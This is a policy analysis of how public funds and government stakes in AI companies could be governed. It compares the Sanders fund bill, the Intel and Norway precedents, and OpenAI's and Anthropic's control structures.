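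A drafting error also weakens the disclosure rules. The commission would have to publish a yearly report on the positions taken by each commissioner who sits on an AI company's board, but another clause forbids commissioners from sitting on those boards, so the report would cover nobody. The drafters presumably meant the representatives.

The seven commissioners would serve five-year terms, and the bill doesn't stagger them. If the first seven took office together, their terms would end together, and a single president and Congress could choose all their replacements. The limit of four members from one party would offer some protection, but anyone who had captured the appointment process could still find agreeable people in both parties.

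#### Where the yearly payments come from

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and would distribute 5% a year. That comes to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million people. Sanders said the money would come from company dividends but acknowledged that many AI firms aren't profitable. Because the government would own only half the shares, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends for the government to receive $350 billion.

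Roll Call reported that the fund would not be allowed to sell its shares, but the text provides only that no payment may require a sale, which seems to leave the commission free to sell. Either way, commissioners who wanted to maintain the payments would need the companies to make large profits or have high share prices. A safety rule that cut the companies' value by 10% would reduce the fund by $700 billion and eventually reduce each person's payment by about $100 a year.

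Parts of the bill are meant to counter this pressure. The bill directs the commission to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The commission's representatives on company boards could pursue these goals even at shareholders' expense, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. The invented fund's directors have this freedom only if the fund's founding document grants it. But commissioners could still face public anger over a smaller payment.

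If the companies lost value, anyone who had come to rely on the $1,000 would bear a loss. Sanders's office also says that the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government, but that is true only in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for its shares.

The bill has one sponsor and has been in the Senate Finance Committee since 18 June, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

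### The votes in Intel

The US government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. It paid $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants Intel was already due to receive. According to LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism*, the government must vote for management's board nominees and proposals and against all others, with a few exceptions that the article considers inconsequential. The government has no seat on Intel's board.

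Axios reported in July 2026 that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% since the deal, which would make the stake worth more than $40 billion, though chip stocks in general had also risen.

But the government gave up some control to get its Intel shares. LPE Project points out that Intel was to receive $5.7 billion of the earlier grants as it met performance milestones. The government could have withheld money if Intel fell behind, much as California could refuse to approve Volkswagen's spending plans. Now it has shares that it must vote as management wishes. An AI company that offered the government a 5% stake on similar terms would give it a reason to want high profits but almost no say in how the company made them.

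### Money, votes and regulation

Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, asks which ownership mechanisms redistribute AI's economic gains and which strengthen public oversight. A government can pursue either aim without the other, though much of the public debate treats them as one. The table applies Wu's two questions to the main options and shows how each option affects a government that also regulates the company.

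| Mechanism | Share of the gains | Say over the company | Government's interest in the share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on profits, paid in cash | Yes | None | Indirect, through future tax revenue |
| Non-voting shares | Yes | None | Direct |
| Shares bound to vote with management, as at Intel | Yes | Almost none | Direct |
| Freely voted shares, as in the Sanders bill | Yes | Up to effective control | Direct |
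| Golden share, as at U.S. Steel | No | A veto over listed decisions | None |

A *golden share* gives its holder special powers that don't depend on how much of the company the holder owns. The government's golden share in U.S. Steel lets it veto the closure of production sites and certain other decisions, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A golden share in an AI company could let a public body veto the release of a model that had failed a safety test, without giving that body a financial reason to approve the release. It would raise no money for the public, and a politician could misuse the veto, but it would avoid the conflict of interest that other kinds of share create.

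Supporters of voting shares think the public should have a say in decisions that could put millions of people out of work. In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue that government stakes have "civic dividends" that critics overlook. Voting shares can also give the public influence over decisions that regulators learn about too late, such as a plan to cut a safety team.

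The main objection from the right is that politicians would use the votes for their own ends. The American Action Forum expects suppliers to worry less about having the best product and more about their relationship with the White House. It also warns that public representatives with identical goals on the boards of rival companies could lead those companies to coordinate. The Sanders bill forbids such coordination, but the forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban. That doubt is reasonable, but the forum goes too far when it calls common ownership of rivals generally illegal, since large index funds routinely own shares in competing companies.

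Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that ownership would give the government an incentive never to let the companies fail. The Sanders bill forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but it couldn't stop a later Congress from rescuing a company with ordinary tax revenue. Congress would be under more pressure to do so if voters received yearly cheques from that company.

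Critics on the left often worry that the companies would gain too much from the arrangement. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that a fund might simply protect AI companies from regulation and competition. Others, including Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser quoted by Axios, want the government to tax the companies instead of taking shares in them.

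Some critics on both sides expect a government that owns shares to regulate badly, and disagree mainly about who would benefit. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the government can't stay neutral towards companies it buys from, taxes, investigates and sometimes prosecutes, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. The Cato Institute's *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* calls on Congress to reject federal stakes altogether.

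The government already has a financial interest in the companies it regulates, because it takes 21% of their taxable profits. The rate is the same for every company, so the government still collects tax if a strict rule moves business from one developer to a rival or to a company outside AI. A stake in OpenAI alone, by contrast, would pay only if OpenAI did well. Altman's plan to include every leading developer would reduce the temptation to favour one of them, but not the temptation to favour all of them over the people their products affect.

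The case of General Motors gives some idea of how much government ownership affects regulation. The US Treasury owned about 61% of the company after rescuing it in 2009, and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later, GM began recalling cars with an ignition fault that it eventually linked to 124 deaths. US safety regulators had passed up chances to investigate in 2007, before the rescue, and again in 2010, when the government owned the company, so their failure needs some explanation other than government ownership.

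The German state of Lower Saxony has 20% of the votes in Volkswagen, and its premier sits on the company's supervisory board. In 2015 the premier's office sent Volkswagen a draft of a speech to the state parliament about the diesel scandal, and the company suggested changes. The premier later said the office sent the draft to check facts and that the criticism of Volkswagen had stayed in. Lower Saxony wasn't the regulator responsible for emissions tests. Still, a government with no stake in a company would find it much harder to explain why it showed a speech about the company's wrongdoing to the company itself.

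### Selling on a schedule

The most direct remedy is to sell the shares. If the invented fund sold a fifth of its original holding each year at steady prices, it would raise $10 billion a year, spend $2 billion of that on grants and invest the rest elsewhere. The loss from a 10% fall in the share price would shrink by $1 billion each year, equal to half a year of grants, and reach zero after five years.

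The fund should set its schedule for selling the shares before it accepts them. Otherwise the companies can lobby against each sale, and they usually dislike large sales, which can depress the share price. A fixed schedule also reduces the risk of insider trading. The fund may learn of a fault in Company A's model weeks before the public does, and selling Company A's shares then could be insider trading. US securities rules generally protect someone who trades under a plan that they adopted in good faith before they had the information. Any later gift of shares would need its own schedule, since it would create the same risk again.

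The drawback is that the fund may sell too early. A government that had sold its Intel shares within weeks would have missed most of a nearly fivefold rise. Directors who keep AI shares because they expect a similar rise may be right about the price, but they will also be betting the fund's money on the companies it is meant to examine.

The Ford Foundation is the best-known example of a fund that sold its shares. It once owned most of the Ford Motor Company's stock, all of it non-voting. It began selling in 1956, when the company first listed its shares, and finished in 1974. Henry Ford II, the founder's grandson, resigned from the foundation's board about two years later, complaining that its staff didn't appreciate the capitalism that had paid for it. The foundation had been drifting from the family for decades, so the sale doesn't fully explain its independence, but it did mean the foundation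 would no longer lose money if Ford's shares fell.

In 2002, the Hershey Trust tried to diversify by selling its controlling stake in the chocolate company. Residents feared for local jobs, Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court, and the trust turned down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley. Employees and local politicians could resist a sale of AI shares in the same way, especially if the buyer was foreign. A fund that sells small amounts on the stock market gives them less reason to object than one that sells a controlling stake all at once.

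Earlier US administrations generally planned to hold their stakes in companies only until a crisis had passed. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* notes that the law behind the 2008 bank and car company rescues included an end date. The Treasury sold its GM shares even at a loss, for over $10 billion less than it had put into the company. By contrast, Washington now owns shares in 40 companies without an exit strategy, according to Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*.

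Diversifying would still leave some exposure. Zuckerman notes that seven technology companies with large investments in AI make up roughly a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of the largest US-listed companies. If the invented fund moved its $50 billion into that index, a 10% fall in those seven companies would still cost it about $1.7 billion, or ten months of grants. An index that left out contributing companies and their largest investors would reduce the exposure further.

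### The 20% limit on foundations

US law already forces some private foundations to sell shares. In 1965 the Treasury complained that foundations with large business holdings could neglect their charitable work and compete unfairly with taxpaying companies. Since 1969, a private foundation and its disqualified persons together have generally been limited to 20% of a company's voting stock. The limit is 35% if someone unconnected to the foundation effectively controls the company.

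Suppose a founder has 30% of Company A's votes and the company gives 5% of its shares to a foundation. The founder counts as a disqualified person because he or she holds more than 20% of the votes in a company that is a large donor to the foundation. Together, the founder and the foundation are well over the limit, but a foundation may keep 2% of a company no matter how much disqualified persons own. The foundation would have to sell the other 3%, normally within five years of the gift, though the tax authority can allow five more for unusually large or complicated gifts. If it missed the deadline, it would owe 10% of the excess shares' value each year, and eventually 200% if it still didn't sell.

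A foundation can hold non-voting shares freely only if its insiders own no more than 20% of the company's votes, so such shares aren't an easy way around this.

The rule limits how much of a company a foundation can own, but not how much of the foundation's money can be in one company. If the invented fund's three companies were worth $1 trillion each, $50 billion split equally would buy about 1.7% of each. Every stake would fall within the 2% allowance, even though the fund owned nothing but shares in three AI companies. Such concentration can last. The Lilly Endowment, one of the largest US foundations, owns about a tenth of the drug company Eli Lilly, and those shares make up most of its assets.

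An AI fund therefore needs a limit measured against its own assets. If the invented fund could hold at most 5% of its money in each contributing company, a 10% fall in all three share prices would cost it $750 million, or four and a half months of grants.

### Norway's ownership cap and published votes

Norway's government fund invests the state's oil revenue abroad. Zuckerman says it holds well over $2 trillion, including more than 2% of all European shares. The finance ministry sets its mandate, and the central bank manages the money. The fund may not own more than 10% of the voting shares in any listed company, so the state can't use it to take control of a company.

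The fund also publishes how it will vote five days before each shareholder meeting and explains its vote when it opposes the company's board. It announced that it would vote against Elon Musk's pay packages at Tesla in 2024 and 2025, but shareholders approved both. Publishing votes lets citizens check how the fund uses its power, but a shareholder with about 1% of a company can rarely change the result.

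DeHaven points out that Norway and Alaska built their funds with revenue from resources that their governments already owned or controlled, unlike the shares Sanders wants AI companies to hand over. More important for the share-price conflict, both funds turned oil money into a broad mix of other assets, while the Sanders fund would start with only AI shares and seems designed to keep them.

In 2019 Norway decided that its fund should sell its shares in companies that only explore for and produce oil and gas, because the state's finances already depended heavily on the oil price. It let the fund keep shares in larger companies that also have other businesses, such as Shell. By the same reasoning, a fund that expects more gifts from AI companies should be especially reluctant to hold their shares, since a slump in the industry would reduce both its assets and its future income.

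The Commons' *What Is the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* summarises an opinion piece in *The Guardian*, which argues that the Norwegian fund's stakes in oil companies make the government less able to push those companies towards greener policies. The example is weaker than it sounds, because the fund doesn't invest in Norway and a ministry separately manages the state's biggest oil holding, a 67% stake in the energy company Equinor.

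The fund's ethical rules provide better evidence that shares can affect policy. An outside council recommends which companies the fund should drop, for reasons such as complicity in human rights abuses. In November 2025 parliament suspended new exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. Ministers had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell some of the world's largest technology companies, which would leave it poorly diversified. Their concern was financially sound, but it also meant that Norway changed the rules to avoid selling a few companies because they made up so much of the fund.

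### Alaska's separate decisions

Alaska separates the people who invest its oil fund from the people who decide what to do with the proceeds. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation chooses the investments, the legislature sets the yearly payment to residents, and the state's revenue department sends the money.

Politics still affects the payments despite the separation. According to the findings section of the Sanders bill, residents received $3,284 each in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The separation also hasn't prevented every conflict on the investment side, as the 2024 dispute over a trustee's introductions showed. But politicians can argue about the size of the payment each year without changing what the fund owns.

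The invented fund could divide its work in a similar way. One committee would manage the shares and know nothing about pending grants, while another would choose grants and have no say over investments. This would also help keep early test results away from anyone who could trade on them. The grants committee would still know that its budget depended on the companies, so the fund should also make each year's budget depend less on that year's share price.

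Alaska limits the yearly withdrawal from its fund to 5% of the fund's average value over five earlier years. If the invented fund set its grants budget at 4% of its average value over five years, a 10% fall in the latest of those years would cut the budget from $2 billion to $1.96 billion. Without averaging, the budget would fall to $1.8 billion. The Sanders bill averages month-end values over a single year, so a crash would reduce people's payments much sooner.

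Averaging only delays the loss. If the shares never recovered, the hypothetical fund's budget would still fall to $1.8 billion after five years. But averaging helps because directors deciding on an awkward grant this spring won't have to worry about next spring's budget.

### The Santiago Principles

State funds also have a voluntary international code, the Santiago Principles. A group of governments with such funds agreed on its 24 practices in 2008, with help from the International Monetary Fund. A fund that follows the code explains its purpose and legal basis, separates the owner's role from the manager's, and discloses its general approach to voting its shares. It also publishes any reasons for investing other than financial return, and avoids using privileged government information to compete with private investors.

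The last of these is the most relevant to a government that holds AI shares. Officials who review unreleased models would know about delays and failures before investors did, and they shouldn't pass that knowledge to the people who manage the shares. The code otherwise fits poorly, because its main purpose was to reassure countries that received investment from foreign governments. It deals less with a government that owns part of a domestic company and decides whether that company may release its products.

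Compliance has been uneven. Funds largely assess themselves, and nobody can fine one that falls short. The economist Edwin Truman began scoring state funds on their public disclosures and governance shortly before the principles existed. Norway's fund ranked at or near the top, and average scores improved over the following years. But some Gulf funds whose governments had helped write the principles were still near the bottom several years later. Truman's scores measure what funds publish, so a high score doesn't prove that a fund is free of political pressure.

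A 2025 US House bill would create a 25-member commission to study a national wealth fund and require it to consult the principles, according to Rep. McGarvey's office (2025). The commission would sit within the Federal Reserve System to give it some independence, and would have two years to report. The requirement to consult the principles is weak, since the commission could read them and recommend something else.

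The hypothetical fund could go further by writing the relevant principles into its founding document and paying an outside auditor to check every year that it follows them. If the auditor found that the investment committee had sold Company A's shares after seeing an unpublished test, someone would need the power to reverse the sale or remove the people responsible.

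## Who enforces the rules and who can change them

A rule in the founding document depends on the goodwill of the people it restricts unless outsiders can enforce it. Someone outside the contributing companies must be able to discover a breach and have *standing*, the legal right to bring it to court. A court or regulator must then be able to impose a remedy that the fund or the company can't ignore. An auditor isn't enough, because an auditor can report an improper share sale but can't reverse it or remove anyone.

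### Who can act on a breach

| Enforcer | How they learn of a breach | What they can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Complaints, yearly filings and demands for documents | Sue to remove directors, recover money or block a change | Few staff, and other political priorities |
| Tax authority | Tax returns and audits | Charge penalty taxes or end a tax exemption | Enforces only tax law, mostly in private |
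| Court | From the parties to a lawsuit | Cancel deals, remove directors, order repayment | Can't start a case |
| Independent auditor | Direct access to accounts and contracts | Report, refuse to approve the accounts, resign | Can't compel anyone, and the fund pays the fee |
| Beneficiary with a right to sue | The public ledger and personal experience | Ask a court for a remedy | Rarely has the right unless a statute or the founding document grants it |
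| Legislature | Hearings, subpoenas and the press | Change the law | Slow, with limited power over an existing private charter |

In the US, a state attorney general usually represents the public in disputes over charities, because a charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous to sue. Pennsylvania's attorney general acted in this role against the Hershey Trust. But a 2016 survey by Columbia Law School and the Urban Institute found only about 355 full-time staff overseeing charities across all the state offices, and the country has more than a million charities. Most attorneys general are also elected, and may not want to sue a large local employer.

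An attorney general's authority over charities probably doesn't extend to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, because the fund is a subsidiary of an ordinary company. If Anthropic broke its promise to keep the fund's shares out of lobbying, an attorney general might still have a case under consumer protection law, which forbids deceptive public statements. That case would be much less certain than one against a charity that had broken its charter.

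The IRS can charge penalty taxes for self-dealing, but it can't enforce a rule that exists only in a fund's founding document, such as a limit on company seats. In 2013 it examined about 0.7% of charities' returns, and confidentiality law generally stops it from revealing which ones. US law partly makes up for this by requiring a private foundation's governing document to forbid self-dealing, so a state attorney general can go to court over a breach the IRS has missed.

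Of those who enforce the rules, auditors see the most but have the least power to act on what they find. In England and Wales, a charity's auditor must report serious problems to the regulator, the Charity Commission. The hypothetical fund's contract could likewise require its auditor to report any breach to the attorney general within 30 days. Only the independent directors should be able to dismiss the auditor.

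Legislatures have little power to fix a single fund after a company has gained control of it. In 1816 New Hampshire tried to take over Dartmouth College by adding trustees chosen by the state, and in 1819 the US Supreme Court ruled that the college's charter was a contract the state couldn't rewrite. Modern incorporation laws usually let a state change the rules for all corporations later, but a law aimed at a single fund would probably be challenged in court.

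### Choosing who can sue

Courts generally won't hear cases brought by members of the public who have no more at stake than anyone else. In California, the attorney general can authorise a private person, called a *relator*, to bring a charity case in the state's name. This saves the attorney general money, but he or she can still refuse to authorise the case.

The invented fund's founding document and gift agreements could give some outsiders a firmer right to sue over listed breaches. Each body that appoints independent directors, such as a union federation or a consumer group, could have this right. A budget of $5 million a year, or 0.25% of the grants budget, would pay these bodies' reasonable legal costs. To discourage hopeless cases, the fund could require two of them to join a case before it pays.

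Standing to sue can also help the companies. In most US states, a donor can sue to enforce a charitable trust it created. If the trust deed limited the money to technical research, Company A, as a donor, could sue to stop a study of job losses, and even a weak case might delay the study for a year. The gift agreement should require each company to give up this right, except perhaps in cases of theft.

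Delaware law also lets stockholders of a public benefit corporation sue if its directors fail to balance profit against the public purpose. They must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, about 22,500 shares would have been enough. If the invented fund's contributors were listed public benefit corporations, the fund could easily own enough shares to sue over a contributor's neglect of its public purpose.

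Shareholders would find it difficult to win such a case. Delaware law protects directors' decisions if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a choice that a person of sound judgment could approve. Directors who released a risky model after a long board discussion would probably meet that standard. People harmed by the model couldn't bring this kind of case unless they owned enough shares.

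### Amendment locks and sunset clauses

An *amendment lock* makes other rules hard to change, usually by requiring a larger majority, an outsider's consent or a delay. In the invented fund, five of the eight independent directors must already approve any rule change. If the companies captured the appointment process under four-year terms, they would gain two allies a year and could have the five votes after the third year. Requiring a second vote a year later would delay them until the fourth year and give the attorney general time to react.

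The lock has to cover itself, because otherwise the board could repeal it by a simple majority and then change whatever it liked. It also has to cover ways of getting round the charter, such as merging the fund into a new body with weaker rules, moving the $50 billion to a subsidiary, or closing the fund and giving everything to a charity the companies prefer.

Delaware court rulings show how much the wording of a voting right matters. In 1989, a court held that a group of stockholders with a vote on harmful charter amendments had no vote on a merger that would have the same effect. In 1998, the state's supreme court upheld a different group's right to vote on a merger because the charter also covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise".

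Rules can also be too hard to change. Beryl Buck, a Californian who died in 1975, left oil company shares worth roughly $10 million to help people in Marin County, one of the richest places in the US. After Shell bought the company, the gift was worth more than $250 million. The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, asked a court for permission to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. The state's attorney general opposed the change, and the foundation lost in 1986.

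A gift of AI shares could outgrow its purpose in the same way. The fund should therefore make its rules on appointments, votes and self-dealing very hard to change, but let the independent directors broaden its purpose with the attorney general's consent. Narrowing the purpose should be harder than broadening it, because a company that fears certain research would want to exclude it.

A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a fixed date or after a particular event. The invented fund could use one for the companies' three board seats, which would lapse after ten years unless five independent directors voted to keep them. The companies would then have to show that their presence had been useful. But if the clause applied to the independent majority instead, the companies could wait for that majority to expire.

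### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that gives money away and controls OpenAI's business. It owns 26% of the company, a stake that would be worth about $220 billion at OpenAI's March valuation. That stake alone wouldn't give it control of the board, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, reports that the foundation can also appoint and remove every director of the commercial company.

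OpenAI's foundation may receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Unlike Anthropic's top-ups, this is a contractual right, so OpenAI's directors can't avoid it by declining to vote for it. But it also means that the foundation, which oversees the company's safety decisions, stands to gain from an enormous increase in the company's value.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. It was incorporated in Delaware and operated in California, so the attorneys general of both states had authority over its plan to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. Either could have gone to court to stop the change. OpenAI accepted conditions to avoid that, and it completed the change in October 2025.

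| Main condition | Who could see a breach |
|---|---|
| The foundation appoints and removes the company's directors | Anyone who follows the appointments |
| The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order safety changes or halt a model's release | The committee and some staff |
| The company's directors consider only the mission, not profit, on safety and security questions | Mostly the directors themselves |
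| The committee's chair stays off the company's board | Anyone |
| The attorneys general get advance notice of major governance changes | The attorneys general, if they learn of the change another way |

The committee is unusually powerful because it can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. But otherwise OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release. To halt a release, the committee therefore has to overrule a decision managers have already made, using information largely from the company.

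Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so when they consider whether to remove the company's directors, they are partly judging themselves. Ellen Aprill, a charity tax scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly making grants. But she said of the directors who serve on both boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

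There are now two exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI had been given a year to find a second foundation director from outside the company's board, and Christiano was appointed shortly before that year ended.

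That appointment is the clearest visible result of the conditions so far. Neither attorney general appears to have taken OpenAI to court over them. OpenAI may have complied with every condition, but outsiders would have trouble telling, since the most important ones concern private discussions. Aprill similarly said that companies don't have to publish much about how they are governed.

The attorneys general had the most leverage before the restructuring, when OpenAI needed them not to object. Now they would have to prove a breach to enforce the conditions. They could also agree to weaken them. In June, Fortune (2026) published a prediction that OpenAI might ask for this if its structure made a stock market listing difficult. California's attorney general had welcomed OpenAI's promise to stay in the state, which suggests that jobs and tax revenue were part of the discussion. Having a second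 state involved gives some protection, because OpenAI would have to persuade both.

A public fund could keep more of this leverage by making the conditions part of a court order. The parties would then need a judge's approval to change them, and outsiders could read the request and object.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trust that oversees Anthropic and the fund that will give money away have names that are easy to confuse. A third body, the founders' company, controls most shareholder votes.

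| Body | What it holds | What it decides | Who chooses its people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | One Class T share with no economic value | Who fills four of the seven seats on Anthropic's board | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |
| Founder LLC | One Class F share with no economic value | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the other three directors | Its members are initially the seven co-founders |
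| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About 847 million Class N shares | Which causes and people get the money | Anthropic |

The trust has no grants budget and doesn't own the fund, but it has some indirect influence because it elects most of the board that must approve the fund's governance rules. The directors it elects could insist that an outsider have a veto over closing the fund. But their duty is to Anthropic, and nobody can require them to insist on this.

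#### Who the trustees are

The trust has five seats. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees: Neil Buddy Shah, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus in October.

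Trustees serve one-year terms and can't hold Anthropic stock directly. Anthropic says they have no financial stake in the company. This removes the most obvious reason to favour profit over safety, but trustees need the support of their fellow trustees to serve another term. Anthropic is also consulted on new trustees, and its founders helped choose the original ones. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

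The trustees may also lack the right expertise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. This is partly fair, since none of the four trustees made their name in AI research. But their main job is to choose directors, and people who have run large institutions may do that better than a specialist would.

#### What the trust can and can't do

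Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic hasn't disclosed. It probably blocks them through the directors it elects. According to the prospectus, as reported in Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees therefore can't order Anthropic to withhold a model, but they can replace four directors who refuse to.

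The trust has a useful right to information. According to loops, before the listing Anthropic had to give it advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A fund could ask for similar notice before a contributing company cuts off a grantee's access.

A trust that can appoint most of a board's directors can still lose its majority while a seat is empty. One of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026, and the seat was still empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie between the two groups unless he had a conflict of interest. The trustees may have had good reasons to take their time, but a fund could avoid the problem by letting an independent alternate vote until the seat is filled.

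#### The founders' votes

The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters other than the trust's board seats, no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg calculates that each founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the LLC votes. As a result, according to the prospectus, ordinary Class A stockholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

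The share expires once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the LLC for 90 days. Until then, a majority of the remaining founders decides how to vote it. Four founders could therefore leave without ending the arrangement, and any two of the other three could then direct 50.1% of the vote. If the founders can't agree, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A stockholders.

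Even after the share disappears, other stockholders will not gain control quickly. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, the board will then divide into three groups whose three-year terms end in different years. This makes a hostile takeover harder, but also makes it harder to replace directors who have done a bad job.

#### Who can change the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes several ways the trust could be amended in 2023. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders, or with the directors until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board. A large enough majority of stockholders could also act without the trustees, and the required majority would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. The company described the trust as a modest experiment, so it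 was reasonable to keep a way to undo it.

The 2026 prospectus gives the trust's share no expiry date, but people can still change the arrangement. Stokel-Walker describes the structure as very hard to alter without wide agreement, but Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the founders get Class E shares, which let them vote on a few specified matters. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' votes as tie-breakers on some corporate issues.

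If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can overrule the trust all work for Anthropic or founded it, and many have most of their wealth in its shares. They would be the wrong people to control an independent fund's board, even though they may care more about Anthropic's mission than an outside investor would, and some joined because of it.

The public has little role in enforcing Anthropic's trust. The original agreement let the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders enforce it, but didn't let members of the public sue trustees who neglected their duty to humanity. If the trust's share ever passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit purpose, but stockholders would have to enforce that duty.

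### The Ben & Jerry's argument

Critics of bodies like the trust usually worry that these bodies will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that such bodies may also do too much. They study what they call self-appointed mission guardians, people who can override investors for the sake of a social mission and answer to nobody else. Investors can't replace these guardians, and nobody can measure benefit to humanity well enough to write a pay contract that rewards them for it.

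The main example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever agreed to give the company a separate board with a majority of independent directors who would choose their own successors. Those directors could protect Ben & Jerry's social mission and the integrity of its brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations.

For about two decades, the Ben & Jerry's board and its parent company, Unilever, settled their disagreements in private. In July 2021 the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, decided to announce, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several US states sold Unilever securities, customers organised boycotts, and the directors and Unilever ended up in court. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

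Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", because the directors harmed investors and caused the permanent sales they had wanted to stop. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, whose nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days, most of the directors who had fired him left the board, and some of the company's most safety-minded researchers later left to start rivals.

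This explains why an investor would want what Fried and Reiter call a *kill switch*, a power for a large majority of stockholders to dismiss the guardians. Fried and Reiter think Anthropic's kill switch has helped the company avoid a similar crisis. They also accept that it makes the trustees less able to pursue the mission, because trustees who know investors can remove them have a reason to be cautious.

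The argument rests on few cases. Fried and Reiter found only three companies with such guardians, and only two where investors had no kill switch. They point out that Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, but its shares also fell about 7% in a single day in January 2022, after its unpopular £50 billion bid for GSK's consumer health business became public, so it isn't possible to say how much of the loss the dispute caused. The paper discloses that Fried has worked as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

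The OpenAI board's reasons for firing its chief executive are also unclear. Fried and Reiter say the directors apparently acted at least partly because of the safety mission, but an independent review found that a breakdown in trust led to the firing, not concerns about safety. Ordinary boards also dismiss chief executives they don't trust, even if they sometimes handle it badly.

On another reading, the Ben & Jerry's directors failed partly because their rights had a gap. They could object to a licence, but Unilever found a way to give the licensee permanent rights without involving them. An AI company might exploit a similar gap by moving a payment promised to a fund, or a model that grantees were testing, into a subsidiary that the gift agreement didn't cover.

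### A fund with no investors

The invented fund has no investors who expect a profit, so much of the conflict that Fried and Reiter describe doesn't arise. They make a similar point about Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which are controlled by bodies with a mission but have no outside investors for those bodies to override. The Hershey Company and the drug maker Novo Nordisk do have investors, but their controlling bodies' missions mostly fit with making money.

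The fund's directors could still damage its mission. Suppose they rush to publish an unfinished test and wrongly report a serious fault in Company A's model. Company A cuts off every grantee's access, and the other two companies do the same. The fund can no longer test any of their models, which was one of its main purposes. If the gift was irrevocable, the fund would keep its money but still lack access to the models.

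Without investors, a bad board is also less likely to be challenged. Unilever's shareholders had a strong reason to watch the Ben & Jerry's board and the money to fight it. Nobody has a comparable stake in whether a public fund spends $2 billion a year well, so a foolish or lazy board with a large endowment could continue for decades. The Hershey trustees, for example, got into trouble over spending and long tenures rather than excessive zeal.

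The fund probably needs a way to replace all eight independent directors, but the contributing companies shouldn't control it. The four outside bodies that appoint those directors could be allowed to replace them if three of the four agreed and the attorney general didn't object. They should have to publish their reasons. A company could try to win over three of the bodies, but that would take more effort than persuading its own stockholders.

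### The pull of the market

Lévesque (2026) makes the more familiar criticism in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, concluding that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interests despite their different legal structures. Google belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation, OpenAI has moved from a nonprofit through a capped-profit hybrid to a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. The report, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, also considers how to enforce the companies' missions.

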